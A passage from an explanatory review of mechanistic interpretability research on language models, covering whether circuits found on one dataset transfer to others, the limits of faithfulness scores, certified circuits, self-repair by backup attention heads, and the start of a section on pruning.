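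The general knowledge benchmark has four options per question, so guessing at random would score about 25%. A model that scores zero has probably stopped giving usable answers. It may have lost its knowledge, or it may be unable to follow the instructions or write a coherent response. The accuracy scores don't show which, but the modest change in perplexity suggests that Qwen3-8B kept much of what it had learned about language.

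### Keystones or dominants?

The community importance index divides the fractional loss caused by a removal by the abundance of what was removed. If abundance means the number of neurons, the keystone neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have an abundance of 0.000072. Accuracy falls by 100%, so

CI = 1 / 0.000072 ≈ 13,900

Zeroing a random 1% of neurons cut the general knowledge score by 30%. The CI is therefore about 30 even for random neurons, because a network can fail completely long before all its neurons are gone. That is the right baseline here, rather than the CI of 1 that in ecology means an effect is proportional to abundance. Per neuron, the keystone neurons are still more than 400 times as important as random ones.

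The result is very different if abundance means activity. If the total activity of the 90 neurons were 10% of the combined activity of all the other neurons (an invented figure), p would be 0.10 and CI would be only 10. Classifying them as keystones or dominants in this sense requires knowing their actual share, but Ji and colleagues selected them for being among the most active neurons on every prompt.

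"Dominant neurons" would therefore probably be a better name. Keystones in Paine's sense would be neurons that are rarely or weakly active but whose removal does great damage. Finding them would require ablations, because their activity would not make them stand out.

### Which components are general?

The components most likely to matter across inputs are the highly active, steady neurons that Ji and colleagues found, at least in models like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where removing them also ruined the prediction of ordinary text. Attention heads seem more specialised. Guo and colleagues' results give a reason to expect this, since a head can attend to the first token whenever copying information would do harm. Among other feed-forward neurons, changing the corpus can greatly alter the ranking of some but barely affect that of others.

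The way researchers choose components exaggerates the contrast between heads and neurons. A search for neurons that are active on four kinds of prompt can only find fairly general ones, while Guo and colleagues picked their Llama head because it was so clearly specialized. To measure how much heads and neurons differ, researchers would need to run the same ablations on both, using the same varied inputs.

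Two importance rankings can be very highly correlated even if a few neurons matter far more on one kind of input than on the other. Suppose ten neurons in a layer of 11,008 move from the bottom of the ranking to the top when the inputs change from prose to code, and the others keep their order. The rank correlation would still be about 0.995. Someone who saw only that number would reasonably conclude that the same neurons matter on both, and might delete the ten that are most important for code.

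## Does a circuit found on one dataset explain another?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a behaviour more or less on its own. This is a stronger claim than a ranking of components by importance. Researchers search for circuits using a set of prompts, often written from a single template, and tend to call the result "the circuit" for a task. If other prompts give a different circuit, the model may be working differently on them, or the search may have found another version of the same computation.

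### Finding and testing a circuit

Each component of a transformer can read what every earlier component has added to the residual stream, so there are a great many possible connections, from about ten thousand in GPT-2 small to about a million in Llama-3.1-8B. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way of choosing among them:

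1. Collect prompts that represent the task. Researchers usually pair each one with a counterfactual prompt, a slightly altered version with a different right answer.
2. On each prompt, score every connection by how much the output changes when that connection is ablated. Many methods estimate this from gradients to save computation.
3. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the top-scoring connections, using as few as possible to reproduce enough of the model's behaviour (typically at least 80%) on a separate set of test prompts.

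The last step relies on a measure of faithfulness, which Rai and colleagues define as

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. G is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the intact model and 0 if it matches the fully ablated model, but it can also be above 1 or below 0.

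Suppose the logit difference, m, is 4 for the intact model and −4 for the fully ablated one. The ablated model gives the counterfactual answer a higher logit because all its internal values come from the counterfactual prompt. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 would give both answers the same logit.

The averaging in step 3 can hide differences between prompts, as it can with any importance score. If a connection scores 0.40 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, its average is 0.04, so it ranks below a connection that scores 0.05 on every prompt. A small circuit may leave out the first connection and then fail on that tenth of the prompts, while its average faithfulness barely falls. Averaging can also put two connections in the same circuit even though they matter on different halves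 of the prompts.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues produced this kind of mixture on purpose by combining prompts from two tasks. One was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, which means keeping track of which item goes with which container. For example, the model might read that a key is in one box and a rose in another, then have to complete a sentence about what one of the boxes contains. The researchers searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition prompts, entity-binding prompts, or equal numbers of both, and kept the top 5% of connections each time.

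| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit each fail on the other task, so the model probably handles the two tasks differently. The circuit found on a mix of both tasks' prompts does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a dataset while containing two mechanisms that each handle part of the data.

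### Variants of the same task

Researchers are unlikely to mix addition and boxes prompts by accident, but a model may also process prompts for a single task in different ways. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants kept each task's rule but changed its complexity (two people or three), its syntax (active or passive) or its domain (names or single letters). They found a circuit on each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. A circuit failed on a test variant if it was less faithful than the circuit found on that variant, by more than the noise from sampling test prompts.

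Three models gave 136 pairs of variants. (The name task is the one described earlier, in which the model must work out which of two people received something.)

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
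| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for continuing a sequence always transferred, so the rate at which circuits generalise varies by task.

One of the largest drops in faithfulness came from changing only which item the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. With the invented logit differences from earlier, a faithfulness of 0.27 would mean the circuit favours the wrong item. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions got further apart.

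When only one of two circuits works on the other's dataset, the mechanism for one variant of the task may include the mechanism for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. A researcher who can run only one search might do better to use the harder prompts. Rai and colleagues also allow that the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap.

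To address this, they group the prompts before averaging. They record which connections have high scores on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns using a standard method, and then find a separate circuit for each group. When they mixed whole tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Grouping also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced such a division in two of the seven pairs.

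For the other 129 pairs, grouping by scores was not consistently better than grouping at random. In these within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of variants, which a researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know. Grouping can only separate mechanisms that the model uses on the dataset, so if every question is about the first item, no grouping will show what the model does with the eighth.

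### Why a known circuit failed on longer prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined one transfer failure in detail. They studied a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for the name task. According to its discoverers, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the remaining name is "Mary".

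Nainani and colleagues added the words "Mary was happy", so that both names appear twice and the algorithm cannot produce an answer. The intact model still gave "Mary" the higher logit about 89% of the time. They also tried prompts in which "Mary" appears three times. The figures below are the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and faithfulness here is the circuit's figure divided by the model's.

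| Prompts | Intact model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the longer prompts, the circuit gave better answers than the full model. Certain heads detect repeated names, and others then steer the output away from those names. In the original prompts, only "John" was repeated, so the only path into the detecting heads that mattered was the one from the second "John". The original search left out the equivalent paths from other words, and the faithfulness test replaced the information on those paths with averages. On the longer prompts, the circuit's detecting heads therefore received information about the second "John" but not about the second "Mary", and the circuit always steered away from "John". In the full model, information about both repetitions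 reaches these heads, which makes the choice harder.

Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary", in addition to the original 110, brought the circuit's faithfulness on those prompts to 0.765. On prompts with "Mary" three times, restoring 20 brought it to 0.778. A fresh search found that all 26 heads were still important and that no new ones were needed, so comparing only the lists of heads would have missed the change. No experiment on the original prompts could have shown that the missing connections matter.

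### Different circuits for the same computation

Conversely, different circuits don't necessarily implement different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave language models a copying task using words that were more or less common. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They tested five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on five sets of words: four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They searched for a circuit three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

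Word frequency affected which connections the search selected, but it accounted for only a small part of the difference between circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366 (connections in both circuits divided by connections in at least one). Circuits for the same band, found with fresh samples of words, overlapped by only 0.385.

Three further tests suggest that the computation was the same. In the first, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70 million parameters, these connections recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Keeping only the connections that appeared in all five recovered just 14% in the largest model. The researchers think larger models have more alternative routes (backup heads are a related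 case), so each search selects different ones and few connections appear every time.

The transfer test added the connections specific to one frequency band to those common to all five conditions. If the added connections were specialised, they should mainly help on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

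The interchange test uses the intact model rather than a circuit. The experimenters run the model on two prompts with different target words and copy its internal state at the last position from one run into the other. If the later layers can use the copied state, the output should switch to the target word of the prompt that state came from. In the four larger models, the output switched at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The rates for same-band and cross-band swaps differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

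Their method did find a difference in the small transformers described earlier, which used separate components for copying and for recalling memorised answers. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The overlap between circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. This was a fairly easy test because the two rules were so distinct, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference in an ordinary language model.

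The negative result has other limits. The transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The method keeps or removes each connection at all prompt positions at once, so it could overlook two bands using the same connection at different positions. All five models come from one family. The only other task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results in a smaller set of tests.

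### Can both findings be right?

The two studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule or the layout of the prompt. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the sentence structure or the position of the answer, any of which could require extra steps. A model could quite plausibly copy rare and common words in the same way but look up the first and eighth items in a list differently.

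Their measures also differ, since Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly counted right answers while Rai and colleagues measured logit differences. In the invented example, a fall in faithfulness from 0.93 to 0.60 reduces the logit difference from 3.44 to 0.80. That could count as a failed transfer even though the right answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual one. Some of the 86 one-way results might therefore disappear if transfer were judged by accuracy, although the fall to 0.27 probably wouldn't.

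One-way transfer is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. In the largest model in the copying study, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits, and they found no sign of a second mechanism in an interchange test. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence that a model sometimes does the same task in two ways. An interchange test on those pairs would help determine whether it does, but the test is harder to design when the prompts have different structures.

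Comparing two circuits' components can't settle whether a circuit found on one dataset explains another. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs of circuits, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks on six tasks in five models. They found that the scoring method can affect which components are in the circuit more than the task does. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56.

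Li and Subramani also found that such circuits weren't specific to their tasks. With the same scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits shared many feed-forward blocks, which seem to be needed for almost everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one prompt to the next. Typically only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts.

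So comparing two circuits' components doesn't by itself show whether the model uses the same mechanism on both datasets. If the components differ, a researcher first has to rule out noise and differences in the mix of prompts, as with importance scores that differ between datasets. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts then shows whether the difference has any effect.

### Faithfulness can favour the worse circuit

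These comparisons assume that a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of equal size. For most tasks, they called a circuit better if it more often gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. They then checked whether the better circuit also had the higher faithfulness score, measured by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's.

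On four tasks in pretrained language models, a circuit found on one dataset often didn't explain another. Four discovery methods each produced a collection of circuits. Under resample ablation, the worse circuit in a pair had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of cases, depending on the method. The difference was usually small, with the higher-scoring circuit worse by about 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also unavoidable when one measure uses probabilities and the other counts answers.

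The errors were much more serious with zero ablation. Geng and colleagues made altered versions of a published circuit for a task about comparing years. Ranking circuits by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. When the order was wrong with zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average.

Their explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit can then outscore one that reproduces the model's behaviour better, because it tolerates the replacement values. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and new prompts. Because they could try up to 50 restorations per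 pair, this shows that outside signals can decide the ranking, but not how often those signals are the main cause of a misranking.

This makes transfer results harder to interpret, because a new dataset may change the replacement values as well as the inputs. The name circuit had a faithfulness of 2.586 on the longest prompts mostly because of what the ablation had removed. Unusually high faithfulness should therefore be checked in the same way as unusually low faithfulness.

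### What a certificate covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) aims to replace these experiments with a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when a limited number of examples are added to, removed from or replaced in the dataset used to find it. The method creates 1,000 random subsets of the dataset by deleting each example with probability p, and runs an ordinary circuit search on each. A component goes into the certified circuit only if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, after allowing for sampling error.

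The guarantee works because a subset that happens to omit all the changed examples gives the same result as before. If someone changes r examples, a random subset omits all of them with probability pʳ, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. It keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95 for their main image experiments. With these values, changing one example can't lower a share of 0.95 below 0.55, but changing two could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one changed example. In some experiments it covered 59, but by this formula that requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, which is practical only with a large dataset.

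The changed example can be anything, including one from a domain that the dataset didn't cover. But moving to a new domain means replacing most or all of the examples, far more than the certificate allows. The guarantee also covers only which components the method selects, not whether the circuit is faithful on any particular input.

Anani and colleagues also tested their certified circuits on new kinds of image, but those results are experimental and carry no guarantee. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers find difficult, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the intact model. They take this as a sign that the certified circuits capture the concept better. However, they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%.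 The certified circuits also can't be a faithful account of what the model does with these pictures, because they are right far more often than the model is.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the outputs of a circuit and the intact model differ by no more than a set tolerance on every possible image within a small distance ε of any of their chosen example images. To do this, they join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input and use a program that calculates limits on the network's outputs. When searching for the circuit, they remove a component only if the program can prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance without it.

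The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do. When an otherwise similar search checked only sampled images, its circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits did so in every case, by design, and were only slightly larger. But a search on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for the sampling version. Hadad and colleagues used small image classifiers and say that current verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

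The guarantee also covers only inputs within distance ε of the chosen examples. A slightly altered copy of a road sign photograph is that close to the original, but a photograph of a different sign probably isn't. Extending the proof to a new domain would require examples from that domain, and the proof would still cover only inputs close to them. For language models, it isn't clear what "close" should mean, because no series of tiny changes turns an English web page into a Polish legal letter.

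## What does ablation miss when other components compensate?

A circuit search looks for components that matter while the rest of the model is intact, so it can miss components that start to matter only when part of the circuit is removed. In language models, these components help compensate for the missing part. This self-repair can give a low ablation score even to a component that normally contributes a lot to the model's output.

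### Three heads and eight backups

In the name task, GPT-2 small usually completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads in its later layers, called name movers, do most of the copying of that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's margin on such sentences, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The margin was 2.57 in the intact model, and zeroing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28.

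This isn't because the name movers contribute little. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so we can calculate its direct contribution to the margin.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads don't add up to the whole margin because other parts of the model also contribute. Removing the name movers takes 2.52 from the margin. The backups restore 1.11 of this, and the other heads restore slightly more, 1.17, because their combined effect switches from lowering the margin to raising it.

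*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of this circuit, reported the backups as a surprise. The researchers knocked out all the name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the margin fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled the eight strongest backups. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

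Gong and colleagues' results for removing whole groups of heads give the following margins:

| | Backups present | Backups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers present | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 | 1.27 |

Removing the backup heads reduces the model's preference for the right name by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they have already been removed. The eleven heads' individual scores add up to 0.67, about half of the 1.30 reduction from removing all eleven together. The model still prefers the right name without them, so other components must also be contributing.

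### The Hydra effect

The researchers who found the backups suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them. *The Hydra Effect* showed that dropout isn't necessary, because a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family also compensated despite being trained without it. Dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

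The DeepMind researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how much the logit of the model's top answer fell and compared this with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose information they might need.

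Researchers found two ways that other components compensate when one is removed. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

It is unclear why training would produce this compensation, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. The researchers conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, so a network that can compensate for the damage learns better. They stress that this is untested.

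### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Conditional co-ablation, a method from Gong and colleagues, instead starts from a set of main heads, S, that the researcher has already identified.

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all possible next tokens.
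2. Zero each of the other heads in turn, and record how much the logits change.
3. Zero all the heads in S together, and record the new logits.
4. Keep S at zero, zero each of the other heads in turn again, and record how much the logits change from step 3.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

The score for a head u is

growth(u, S) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

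The "size" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over the prompts. The variance weights each token by the probability the intact model gave it. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and the size is zero. The method doesn't require the right answers. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, even if it is very important.

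With the three name movers as S, the growth score had a ROC-AUC of 0.941 for the eight known backups. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best importance score from the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so the subtraction helps a lot. Still, the growth score's top eight heads included only four of the backups.

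The response depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues tested this by trying 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage done, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. When they used these sets as S instead of the name movers, the average score fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

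The test also favours the method somewhat, because the original researchers had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements of the intact model. On this list, the growth score reached 0.983, while ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.444.

To check that the backups' response also preserves the answer, they removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. But the growth score may be a much rougher guide to repair elsewhere. In twelve tests with four types of main head, its rank correlation with measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

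### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the main component is in place. Suppose a main component M normally supplies a margin of 2. Component B supplies whatever part of this is missing, and component N never affects the output:

margin = 2 × [m + (1 − m) × b]

Here m is 1 if M is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is defined the same way for B. N doesn't appear in the formula.

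| Also removed | Margin with M present | Margin with M removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 2 |

While M is present, removing B or N changes nothing. Turning either one slightly up or down also changes nothing, so their gradient-based scores are zero too. If B and N are equally active, any importance score based on these measurements will be the same for both, however many prompts the researcher tries. With M removed, B's effect is 2 and N's is still 0.

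The proof covers only scores calculated from one component at a time, using its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Other measurements of the intact model can reveal real backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and the ranking scored 0.93 without ablating any. Ranking heads by how much they attended to the right name scored 0.96, but that requires knowing what a name mover does. Real backups are also partly active in the intact model, where they contribute +0.57.

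It may be possible to find candidate backup heads without ablating anything, but showing that they would take over still requires removing the main heads. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from either the activity ranking or the growth score. Using the growth score gave a result closer to that of removing the real backups.

### Opposition that was already there

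A network can appear to repair itself even if it has no backup components. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the margin and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the main one adds, for a total of 2. Removing the main component also stops the subtraction, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3, and it looks as if another component had made up the missing 1.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair is. They gave pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail to four language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons were central to judging whether a statement was true. Giving these neurons the values they had on the other statement in the pair cut the margin between "true" and "false" by 53% to 57%.

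Ahmad and colleagues then changed these core neurons gradually. Their dose, λ, is +1 when a neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a line:

contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution at the halfway point, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is called a relay. It contributes less as the core's signal weakens, which adds to the damage.

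One neuron in the Qwen model has an own contribution of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so it contributes −2.95 at the normal dose, −1.79 halfway to full reversal of the core's signal, and −0.63 at full reversal. It opposes the right verdict throughout, but less strongly as the signal is reversed. This alone makes the margin fall by less than the core's own contribution would suggest.

Of 81 later components, most of them single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio might not hold for components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

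The evidence that the response changes with dose is stronger than the evidence that it changes linearly. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two intermediate doses not used in the fit, depending on the model. But quadratic curves through the same points had about a sixth as much squared error as the lines. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, so the line doesn't apply there. The main experiments also cover only one task, with the answer read from a single token.

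The dose scale shows why zero ablation can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the halfway value is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, far past the value for a false statement. On the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the signal for "false". In both cases, the ablation replaces the neuron's information with strong evidence for "false" instead of just removing it, which is the spoofing problem described earlier.

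### What would separate the two accounts?

Both accounts predict that when a component is removed, others will contribute more to the right answer. They differ on whether those other components were opposing the main one beforehand, and on whether the components respond gradually or switch on.

A negative slope doesn't show that a component opposes the right answer. For example, a component with an own contribution of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 adds 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 at a dose of zero. It supports the right answer throughout, but it is still a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition.

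In their test on GPT-2 small's name task, Gong and colleagues varied two of the name movers and found reliable negative slopes in seven of the ten later heads they could test. The steepest slope by far, at −0.89, belonged to a head known for suppressing whatever word the model is about to predict. Released opposition describes that head well, but it describes the backups less well because, as a group, they were already adding 0.57 to the margin before the researchers removed anything.

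However, Gong and colleagues' data on the shape of the response support the rival account. The researchers turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured how much removing a backup then reduced performance on average. The reductions were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, which rise almost in a straight line, with no sign of a switch. The backups could still be switching on abruptly at a different point for each prompt, because the average over many prompts would then rise smoothly.

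The two mechanisms can also occur together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured them separately on the name task. In six models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data, they zeroed or turned down enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove about 0.8 from the margin directly. They then calculated how much came back because suppressing heads suppressed less, and how much came from changes in other heads. Four of the models gave these results:

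| Parameters | Directly removed | Less suppression | Other heads | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

A negative fall means the margin rose. Feed-forward blocks and the rescaling of the final state account for the rest. In the smallest model, most of the repair came from reduced suppression. In the next, suppression increased slightly, and other heads more than made up the loss. So neither account explains self-repair in every model, even on the same task.

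Repair was also less complete in larger models. The three smallest models recovered all of the loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered about 32%. There is only one trained model of each size, so differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance variation in training. The largest model still had useful backups. When Gupta and colleagues froze selected heads so that they couldn't respond, the margin fell by a further 0.30, although the net change across all the other heads had been only 0.07. That net change may have been small because some heads' harmful responses cancelled out other heads' helpful ones.

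In another experiment, they cut only the direct path from the removed heads to the backups. The backups hardly responded, so they seem to react to changes elsewhere in the network rather than to the missing input. This is compatible with a gradual response, because Ahmad and colleagues' slopes include indirect routes.

A better test would turn all three name movers down gradually and plot each backup's contribution on each prompt. If a backup only stopped opposing the answer, its contribution would start below zero and rise towards zero. If it had been held in reserve, its contribution would start near or above zero and grow, and if it worked like a switch, its curve would stay flat and then jump. Head 6 of layer 10 would be a good place to start. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21, while Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope. They altered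 different sets of heads and measured contributions differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Is self-repair a form of insurance?

A backup provides insurance, in the ecological sense, if it keeps working under conditions where the main component fails. For a language model, those conditions are the inputs, which ordinary ablation experiments hold fixed.

None of these studies tests whether backup heads help when an unusual input makes the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues tried two other sentence patterns and could use the growth score to find the backups almost as well, at 0.93 and 0.92, but the task was the same and the experimenters still caused the failure. *The Hydra Effect* lists as an open question whether the same heads compensate in different contexts.

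In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models cope with damaged inputs, such as prompts with missing or misspelled words. Even small transformers trained only on clean number sequences could often continue a damaged sequence correctly. Removing half or all of the heads in any one layer hardly changed the models' accuracy on average, so the recovery didn't depend on the heads in any single layer. Garg and Beck treat this as a different problem from repair after ablation, and they didn't test whether backup heads were involved.

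The name movers and their backups may show response diversity, since only four of the eight backups closely resembled name movers. But both rely on the same earlier heads to detect the repeated name, so an unusual sentence that causes errors in those heads may make both fail.

Counterweights could provide a different kind of protection. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the margin when it is right and −3 when it is wrong, while other components add 2 either way. The margin is then 5 or −1. A counterweight that cancels 40% of the main component's contribution changes these to 3.8 and 0.2, so the model gets both answers right, though with a smaller margin in the usual case. Because the counterweight adds no information of its own, this works only if the other components are right when the main one is wrong.

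To test whether the backups act as insurance, an experimenter could identify the name movers and backups on ordinary sentences, then leave the name movers in place and change the inputs. The new inputs could include sentences with more names, sentences in other languages and the longer prompts in which both names appear twice. The experimenter would use half of the prompts of each kind to find where the name movers contribute little or favour the wrong name, and the other half to measure how removing the backups affects performance. Using separate halves avoids mistaking a few unlucky prompts for a kind of input on which the name movers fail.

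The results might look like one of these invented patterns, which give the fall in margin when the backups are removed:

| Inputs | Backups act as insurance | Backups fail too |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Name movers fail | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The experimenter would need to use the same replacement values throughout, and compare the effect of removing the backups with that of removing random heads from the same layers, in case the new inputs make the model more sensitive to any damage. It would also be worth removing the backups both individually and together. The four backups that don't closely resemble name movers may be the most likely to keep working when the name movers fail, but some of them copy the wrong name on ordinary sentences, so they could make the failure worse.

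## What does pruning remove that other inputs need?

Ablating a backup head is temporary, but pruning removes it permanently, even if a later input needs it. Running a pruned model on inputs that weren't used to compute the importance scores therefore tests those scores directly, because it shows what the model has lost.

### From calibration text to deleted weights

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so engineers usually prune it after training and do little or no training afterwards. A typical procedure has these steps:

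1. Choose a calibration set, often 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from a collection of web text such as C4.
2. Run the intact model on it and record the activations.
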